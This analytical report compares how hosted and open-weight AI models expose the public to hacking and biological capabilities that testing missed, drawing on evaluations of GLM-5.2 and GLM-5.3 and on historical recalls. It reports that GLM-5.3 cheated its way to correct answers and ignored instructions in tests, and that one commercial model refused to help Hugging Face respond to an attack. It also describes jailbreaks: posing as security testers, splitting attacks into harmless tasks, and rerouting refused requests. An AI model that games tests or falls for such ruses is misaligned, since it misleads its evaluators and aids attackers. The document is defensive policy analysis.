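For a hosted model, the exposure window usually has five steps: someone starts to misuse the capability, the provider notices, its staff work out what went wrong, they build a fix, and the fix reaches every user. These steps are very different for a model with open weights.

| Step | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| First misuse | Happens on servers that the provider can monitor | Happens on the attacker's own machines |
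| Detection | The provider can notice suspicious requests | Someone has to notice the effects, or find the capability in a test |
| Diagnosis | Staff can study what the user asked and what the model answered | Anyone can test a copy, but without the attacker's records |
| Repair | The provider adds a filter, retrains the model or withdraws it | The developer trains a safer version, or the people at risk improve their defences |
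| Reaching everyone | The provider changes the model on its servers | Every person or organisation at risk needs protection |

The developer of an open model can train a safer version as quickly as a host could. But it can't see misuse on other people's machines, and an attacker has no reason to install the new version. The missed capability therefore stays usable until the possible targets have protected themselves.

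A host can also shut a model off before repairing it. When Anthropic did this with Fable 5, 18 days passed before the US government lifted its controls. Users had no access during that time, but nobody could misuse the model either, so the repair time did not lengthen the exposure window.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The fullest public account of these steps is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The attackers told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they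 split the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic had expected models to get better at such work, but was struck by how quickly they had improved.

That December, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told the U.S. House of Representatives that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. One of its automated monitoring systems flagged the activity, and staff began to investigate immediately. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. The attackers may therefore have kept some access for up to three and a half weeks. Anthropic also improved its filters for cyberattacks, so the fix also applied to other users who might try the same approach.

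Two weeks is a long time when an attack is mostly automated. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an attack and get inside, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. According to CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack*, some members of Congress pressed Graham on the delay. Representative Seth Magaziner thought a request to look for vulnerabilities should trigger an instant flag. That might have caught the campaign sooner, but security staff make the same request about their own systems, so the rule would produce many false alarms.

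A few of the break-ins succeeded. Banning the accounts stopped Claude from continuing the attacks, but it did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered, which the victims had to secure themselves. Anthropic found evidence that the intruders had passed their access on to other teams.

### How long misuse ran in later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Some ran longer than the espionage campaign had before anyone noticed it. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen API key, a code that lets software use a customer's account, for about three weeks. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month, entirely on stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 organisations. Stolen keys make detection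 harder because the requests seem to come from the rightful customer. A team in Russia began using Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones in mid-May, so the project could have run for up to three and a half months.

These detection times aren't typical, because Anthropic selected its most notable cases and the report can't include misuse that nobody has discovered. Even so, a host can find and stop a good deal of misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, counting only those with enough detail to study.

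Slow detection does less damage if safeguards have already limited what the model will do. A researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave limited help, mainly with data analysis and study planning.

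Bans also don't always last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and later changed the service to send requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Some products built with Claude don't need it to run. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local computers with a local model, so banning the consultant did not affect it.

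### The head start before open models catch up

Since nobody can withdraw open weights, defenders benefit from time to prepare before attackers get them. The policy researcher Helen Toner called this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It begins when people can clearly see that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and ends when that ability becomes widely available.

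Toner argues that training the best model of the day gets more expensive, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Toner concludes that trying to permanently prevent an ability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls and would still fail, but she supports delaying its spread to give people time to build defences.

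In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted ones at hacking as of July 2026.

The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks range in difficulty from those suited to technically minded novices to those for experts with over ten years' experience, and each model got five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a hosted model released five months earlier.

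The longer figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack on its own. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the head start seems to be shrinking, though two new models are not much evidence of a trend. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it ran fewer network tests and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap is probably slightly smaller. Raschka found similar lags in general ability. But AISI's results don't show how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it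 saw in two hosted models in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The safeguards on hosted models affect how much the head start is worth. If they fail, as they did in the espionage campaign, attackers can use the hosted model while defenders are still preparing. Safeguards can also slow copying. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's researchers tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. They then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. But filters on dangerous topics may not be enough to prevent such copying. Anthropic found in experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects.

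A head start is also useful only if somebody knows what to prepare for. Suppose a hosted model has an ability that its developer missed, and an open model reaches the same level five months later. If the developer discovers the ability after four months, defenders have one month left to prepare. If nobody discovers it, defenders have no reason to prepare during any of the five months. If the first model with the ability is open, attackers can have it on the day of release. For this reason, Toner wants better forecasts of dangerous abilities as well as delays in releasing them.

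### What Project Glasswing did with its head start

Project Glasswing shows what defenders can do when a developer recognises a capability in time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it thought no company yet had strong enough safeguards for such a model.

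Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in the two most serious categories. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organisations would join.

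Repairs took much longer. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which contained 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws by the model's estimate. Security experts checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. By the time of the update, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

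That count is probably too low, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many of the reports were recent. But there were also too few people to fix the flaws. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they were already dealing with a large number of poor bug reports written by AI. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

Companies that could repair their own code fixed flaws faster. Customers using Claude Opus 4.7 in a new security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That count includes less serious flaws, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75 open-source fixes, but it suggests that a head start is more useful when the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it.

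### How fast patches reach users

Software researchers usually wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before they publish the details, so that users have time to install a patch. If a patch is ready sooner, they publish about 45 days after its release.

Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it could rise as maintainers get to the harder ones. Two weeks to patch and 45 days to install add up to about two months, which fits within a four-month head start. If the patch takes the full 90 days, users have about one month left to install it. Both calculations assume that defenders find the flaw on the first day and that users update promptly, which owners of industrial equipment often can't do.

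Attackers can work much faster. In one 2025 case, Claude needed one to four hours to break into a target, and some later attacks took about as long. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Epoch AI's Firefox experiments showed that an open model can also turn a published fix into a working attack before users have received the fix.

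Some defences also become less effective over time. Antivirus programs recognise malicious software by features that researchers have seen before. A Russian espionage group set up AI agents to check whether security products could detect its tools and to rewrite any that were detected. Defenders used to gain time by detecting a tool, because the attackers then had to build a new one, but this group could replace its tools automatically.

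### Defences that take longer to build

Patching software is only one way to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They divide adaptive measures into three kinds by when they take effect. Avoidance makes misuse harder or more costly, defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after an attack.

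An attacker might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff to spot the emails and by letting very few people open its most sensitive files. If an attacker gets in anyway, false documents planted on the company's servers may make the stolen files less useful. All of these measures also work when the attacker uses an open-weight model.

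Remedies are of little use against irreparable harms, so a government worried about an AI-assisted pandemic needs avoidance and defence in place before the first attack. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She argued in 2025 that the buffer for one biological ability had already begun, because tests suggested that AI would soon help novices make known pathogens.

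Toner also warns that the buffer could be too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes already public models much more capable. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months applies only to hacking, and the lag in biology may be different. If it were similar, a government might have time to buy masks and tighten checks on DNA orders, but would be very unlikely to develop a universal flu vaccine.

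## How missed capabilities come to light when use cannot be seen

A company that hosts a model can read what users ask and what the model answers, see which account sent each request, and compare that account's activity with others. These records can reveal a capability that testing missed, because staff can see what a user attempted and whether it worked. Anthropic learned this way how much of an espionage campaign Claude could carry out by itself.

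The developer of an open-weight model has these records only for people who use its own hosted version. Other companies that host the model can keep similar records on their customers. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, but critics replied that such measures are harder to enforce once people have the weights. An attacker who wants privacy can avoid these hosts by running the model on other machines. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe expected criminals to do this with teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them with only occasional supervision.

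### What outsiders can still observe

Download counts show how popular a model is, but not what people do with it. A university that installs a model on a hundred machines may add a hundred downloads, while a criminal who copies the files from an acquaintance adds none.

Modified versions of a model are more informative when people publish them, because anyone can then test them. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, mentions that unrestricted versions of GLM-5.3 were circulating online by the end of September. But a group that modifies a model for a serious attack has no reason to publish its version.

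Victims of an attack can recover malicious code and server logs, but these seldom show which model the attackers used, because several models, or a skilled person, could have written much the same code. To identify the model, investigators usually need evidence from the attackers' side, such as saved conversations or a seized computer. Attackers sometimes leave such evidence on other people's machines. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, mentions a reported case in which attackers ran an open-weight model on a cloud system they had hijacked.

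Outside testing is easier with open weights because anyone with enough computing power can download the model and test it for as long as they like without asking the developer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US testing centre, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. To measure the full abilities of the hosted models it used for comparison, it needed versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. Outsiders may therefore find a missed capability sooner in an open model than in a hosted one, but by then the developer can't withdraw the model.

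### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16, 2026, without reporting any tests of the model's hacking ability or safeguards. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on security evaluations by two outside companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, and on researchers' concern that the model would make hacking cheaper.

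CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released in February. One of its main tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 possible achievements, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker wants. Across all the flaws, GLM-5.2 managed 21.4% of them, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

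GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused to build an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place throughout and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. CAISI did not assess what GLM-5.2 might do after more training.

Z.ai partly answered that question on August 14, when it announced GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the new model used the same base as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from further training. In its announcement, Z.ai described "emergent cyber capabilities", which usually means abilities nobody deliberately trained. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by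 letting it practise in controlled environments. The training may have worked better than Z.ai expected, but the company was trying to improve this ability.

Earlier scores had also pointed in this direction. *GLM-5.3*, an August article on the site noze, reports that GLM-5 scored 43.2% and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. The article cautions that CyberGym doesn't measure how well a model finds new flaws. The benchmark's creators reported 759 crashes, from which manual checks confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

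Z.ai thought GLM-5.3 was capable enough to justify delaying the publication of its weights for two weeks. Selected security partners used the model in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few companies with closed models.

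### What the later assessments found

On September 17, about three weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released, CAISI published an assessment calling it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. According to 日本時事新聞, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 an ExploitBench score of about 9.8 out of 16 (61%), nearly three times GLM-5.2's score in July and slightly above Mythos Preview's. The comparison with July is only rough, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, which raises the score.

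Anthropic followed on September 29 with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though it could also help defenders.

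Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. It competes with Z.ai, which it has accused of copying Claude, and it sells hosted models partly by promoting their safeguards. The finding about GLM-5.3's ability is still well supported, because CAISI and other testers reached similar results. The comparison of safeguards is less certain, because Anthropic chose the techniques and tested a rival's model against its own. That comparison also matters less for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

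Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly drew the wrong conclusion about GLM-5.3. On October 2, it had reported, based on a test of GLM-5.2, that advanced attack-writing ability had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models. GLM-5.3 then scored 0.61 out of 16 on the same test, ExploitBench, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. When staff read the logs, they found that the model had submitted no code for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks.

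The institute changed three settings in the software that connected the model to the test, including whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. GLM-5.3 now reached the most advanced level of attack in eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did. Running all 41 tasks cost about $679 in estimated usage fees. The test ran V8 without the other protections in a real browser, and the flaws were already public, so descriptions of them may have been in GLM-5.3's training data. Even with these limitations, the first result was far too low for a model that anyone could download and study.

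The low score was easy to question because Z.ai had already published a much higher one, about 8.70. A tester looking for a capability that nobody has noticed has no published score to compare against, and might accept the first result.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. In late October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). But the model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, and Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it got some of its correct answers by cheating. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, Z.ai limited which websites the model could reach in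 its own ExploitBench run to prevent such cheating.

### The potential was already public in June

If further training turned GLM-5.2's base into GLM-5.3, anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the material from which Z.ai made the stronger model. The two-week delay in August kept the finished version from the public, but Z.ai could not take back the base. The important release decision would then have been the one in June, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 without reporting any results on its hacking ability.

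Whether GLM-5.2 had a missed capability depends on how easily someone else could have added it. Z.ai had a skilled team, suitable practice tasks and a lot of computing power. If Anthropic is right, it also had answers copied from stronger hosted models. An amateur with a downloaded copy had none of this. An intelligence agency or another AI company might have managed similar training within months, and outsiders might not have known. Z.ai hasn't said what the extra training cost, which would best show how many groups could have done it.

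Ordinary tests of GLM-5.2 gave little sign of how far it could improve. The clearest evidence was GLM-5.3, a later model from the same developer, which scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 even after the Japanese institute corrected the settings. A missed capability in open weights can come to light when someone trains the model further and publishes the result, although others may have done the same privately. A developer can try such training before release, but it has to guess how much effort others will make.

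### Lambert's reply

A hacking ability that shows up in tests may still do little harm in practice. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that this was true of GLM-5.3. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". Lambert considered GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if the weights of Mythos had leaked then, with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

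Lambert treated GLM-5.3's release as a test of earlier warnings. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely. If an equally capable model was now available to everyone and no disaster had followed, these warnings looked exaggerated.

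By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had spent more than four months finding and fixing flaws. An attacker with the same ability in April would have faced much less prepared targets. A quiet September is partly evidence that the defenders' head start helped, so it can't show that it was unnecessary.

Lambert became less confident after the "Black October" wave of newly disclosed flaws. At the end of that month, Lambert still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and admitted that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly change in how companies maintain software. Lambert also pointed out that a working attack is only one step towards harm. Someone using Epoch AI's attack on Firefox, for example, would still have to put it on a website and get people to visit. That might explain why so little had happened.

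Black October alone doesn't settle the matter, because both defenders and attackers use AI to look for flaws, several capable models were available, and a disclosed flaw doesn't show which model was used to find it.

### How much the absence of known attacks shows

The value of Lambert's evidence depends on how likely people would have been to hear about an attack if one had happened.

Suppose an analyst thinks before release that a model has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous, meaning that attackers will use it to do serious harm. If it is dangerous, the analyst expects an average of four serious misuses. If the model's weights are open, each misuse has a 0.1 chance of becoming a reported case, which requires someone to notice it and trace it to the model. If the model is hosted, the chance is 0.7 because the provider has records. A harmless model never produces a reported case.

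Imagine 1,000 releases of open weights like this one. In 300 of them the model is dangerous, and each dangerous model produces an average of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 reported cases. If the misuses are independent and their number varies randomly around the average, the chance that a dangerous model produces no reports is *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 0.67. About 201 of the dangerous models and all 700 harmless ones will therefore produce no reports. If no attacks are reported, the probability that a model is dangerous falls only slightly, from 0.3 to 201 out of 901, or about 0.22.

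A dangerous hosted model produces an average of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 reported cases, so the chance of no reports is about 0.06. About 18 of the 300 dangerous models produce no reports, and the probability that a model with no reports is dangerous falls to 18 out of 718, or about 0.025. The absence of reports is therefore much stronger evidence of safety when a model is hosted.

The result also depends on how many misuses the analyst expects and how long people have been watching.

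| Serious misuses expected so far if the model is dangerous | Probability of danger after no reports: open weights | Probability of danger after no reports: hosted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.008 | Almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| 0.33 (one month, at a rate of four a year) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 (one year, at a rate of one every 20 years) | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Lambert's argument works well against the most alarming predictions. If GLM-5.3 had led to 40 serious attacks by October, someone would almost certainly have traced at least one to the model. An attack that shut down hospitals across a country would have been obvious even if nobody knew which model the attackers had used. The absence of such events is evidence that GLM-5.3 did not cause immediate, widespread disaster.

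A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that a handful of serious ones haven't happened, especially after little more than a month. If dangerous models lead to four serious misuses a year, one quiet month lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 0.3 to only 0.29 for open weights, and not much further for a hosted model. Reporting delays weaken the evidence further. Anthropic discovered the Claude espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 but didn't publish its account until November, even though it had the attackers' requests. With the same delay, the public wouldn't yet have heard by early October 2026 about an attack in September.

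The absence of reported harm is almost no evidence about very rare disasters. A model that would help someone cause a pandemic once every 20 years on average will probably seem harmless for its first year, whether it is hosted or open. To assess such risks, analysts have to rely on tests of what the model can do and on evidence about who might use it.

### How to trace more misuse of open models

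The example's 0.1 chance of a reported case would result if victims noticed half of serious misuses and investigators connected a fifth of those to the model. If investigators connected three fifths instead, the chance of a reported case would rise to 0.3, and the probability of danger after no reports would fall to about 0.11 instead of 0.22. If the chance of a reported case were 0.5, that probability would fall to about 0.05.

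Cloud companies are well placed to help, because few attackers own the hardware to run the largest models. Without reading every customer's data, these companies can notice when someone hijacks an account and suddenly uses it for heavy computing. If they kept the files and logs from such cases, investigators could identify the model and perhaps recover the attackers' instructions. Companies that host open models for paying customers can also check requests, as Anthropic does for Claude.

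Victims' reports would be more useful if they recorded signs of AI involvement. A government that already collects reports of cyberattacks could ask victims whether the attackers seemed to use AI agents, and to save any instructions or model files they find. Security teams can also set up decoy systems that look valuable but exist only to record what intruders do. These could show when AI agents are attacking, though not always which model they run on.

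Test results could help investigators decide where to look. Japan's AI Safety Institute proposes combining records of which flaws a model can exploit with other information about those flaws, so that companies know what to check and patch first, 日本時事新聞 reports. Investigators could use the same records to watch for attacks on flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit but GLM-5.2 could not. A rise in such attacks soon after GLM-5.3's release would be a reason to suspect the new model, though not proof. The institute warns that a successful benchmark result doesn't by itself show which flaw the model's code used, and it hasn't tested whether its method improves patching decisions.

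AI can also help defenders examine evidence faster after an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a commercial model refused to help Hugging Face respond, so the company used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). A host that wants defenders to trace attacks quickly may therefore need to give security teams less restricted access.

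None of this would reveal what a group does on its own hardware before it attacks, and well-funded groups are the most likely to have such hardware. Investigators who rely on weak evidence could also blame the wrong model. Better monitoring would make a year without detected misuse after an open release more informative, but it would still be less informative than such a year on a service whose provider can read the requests.

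## What happened when products were recalled and information withdrawn

Past product recalls and government attempts to suppress dangerous documents can test the claim that nobody can undo an open release. Recalling a product should be easier than recalling model weights, because the maker often knows who bought it and most buyers want it fixed. A document is more like a set of weights, because anyone who has it can copy it.

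### Vioxx

The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. About 2 million people were taking it at the time, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. More than 80 million people had used it by then.

The first clear warning came in 2000 from a trial that compared Vioxx with another painkiller, naproxen. The Vioxx patients had more than twice the risk of a heart attack, but researchers disagreed about whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. A later trial tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon by comparing it with a placebo. It found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes for every 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease, and Merck withdrew the drug. *Risk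 of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), a study of 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among patients in California, more than a quarter of them fatal, found no sign that naproxen protected the heart.

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) mentions a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide, which is roughly the trial's 16 per 1,000 applied to 80 million users. That is probably too high, because many people took Vioxx only briefly, and the same researchers found a higher risk only after three months of continuous use. David Graham of the FDA, who led the California study, estimated with colleagues that there were 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

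Merck could have known about the danger sooner. Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied the records of British patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure, and compared each patient's prescriptions just before the event with the same patient's earlier prescriptions. The danger showed up in data from the drug's first two years on the British market, more than three years before the withdrawal. The researchers knew which harm to look for, though. Regulators at the time relied mainly on reports from doctors and patients, who are unlikely to suspect a drug when a 74-year-old has a heart attack. By one estimate, doctors and patients fail to report more than 90% of serious drug reactions.

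Merck withdrew the drug quickly once it had decided to act. Pharmacies stopped selling it, and Merck offered to pay patients for their remaining tablets (PBS, 2004). Patients who kept their tablets would soon run out anyway.

### Takata airbags and other car recalls

A faulty car part can stay in use for decades. Airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata could decay, especially in hot and humid places, and then explode in a crash and spray metal at the people inside the car. The recalls began in 2008 and grew to about 67 million inflators in the United States. By February 2026 the inflators had killed at least 28 people there and injured more than 400, according to *New Stellantis "do not drive" recall* (Samilton, 2026).

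Repairs took many years, though the figures below count slightly different things.

| Date | Share repaired | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Under 6% | Recalled Honda and Toyota cars |
| September 2017 | 36% | All affected US vehicles |
| January 2021 | About 75% | Inflators repaired or "otherwise accounted for" |
| February 2026 | About 98% | All affected US vehicles |

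The 2014 figure, from Insurance Journal (2014), was low partly because Takata could not make replacement parts fast enough. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that 20 million vehicles still had the faulty parts. The 2021 figure comes from *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

The latest figure, which NHTSA gave to Samilton, may be too high. According to the trade newsletter Dealership Guy, the vehicle-history company CARFAX counts 4.8 million unrepaired vehicles still on the road, which would be more than a tenth of the vehicles affected. NHTSA may be leaving out cars that it classes as unreachable, for instance because they were exported or scrapped without notice to the authorities. Up to 30% of the Takata vehicles were in that class.

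Most recalls get less effort than this one did. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average repair rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The rate is about 87% for cars up to three years old, but it falls as cars change hands and their owners stop going to the dealer. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles get a new owner or address every year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with an outstanding recall might not be receiving its letters. Others misunderstood the letters. Many Takata owners thought the airbag might merely fail to inflate, or that a seatbelt would keep them safe. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as the main reason for not getting a repair, even though the repair was free.

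A recalled product can stay in use even after repeated attempts to contact its owner. Honda recalled a 2002 Accord in 2011 and tried more than 300 times to contact its owner, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). Nobody repaired the car, and its airbag later killed someone in a crash in Kentucky.

Stronger measures do help. NHTSA reported that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers rose from 6% to 82% in the ten months after an urgent warning not to drive them. Australia stopped owners from registering unrepaired cars and reached a completion rate of 99.9%. A government can enforce such a rule because cars have number plates and are hard to use in secret, but a downloaded model has no plate and no registration to renew.

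### Two attempts to stop publication

In the best-known American attempt to suppress dangerous technical information, the government sued in early 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government went to court after a draft reached the Department of Energy, and Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously harm the freedom of the press, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear annihilation.

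The ban lasted about six months. Only drafts of the article existed, so there was little to withdraw, but the public sources Morland had used were still available. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, used such sources to write a long letter about the bomb's design and sent copies to several newspapers. A Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on September 16, and the government gave up the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. By then the court case had drawn far more attention to the subject than a small magazine could have.

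In the second case, the delay gave experts time to change their minds. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Neither paper had been published yet, but journal reviewers had read the manuscripts and Fouchier had spoken about the work at a conference.

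Officials hoped to give the full details only to scientists who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that setting up such a system quickly would be too difficult, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the board read revised versions, which explained, among other things, that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board then supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Meanwhile, flu researchers had agreed to a pause in such experiments that lasted about a year, and the US government had introduced a policy for reviewing risky biological research.

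### Gun files and model weights

Withdrawal achieves much less when the public already has the file. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted plans for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely on a 3D printer. Within days the US State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether export rules covered them. The group complied, but *Forbes* reported that people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days, and copies were soon on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay. The department had removed the official source and warned other American publishers that they might be breaking export law, but anyone willing to search for a few minutes could still find the files.

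On February 24, 2023, Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA language models, deciding case by case who could have them. On March 3, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time that a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

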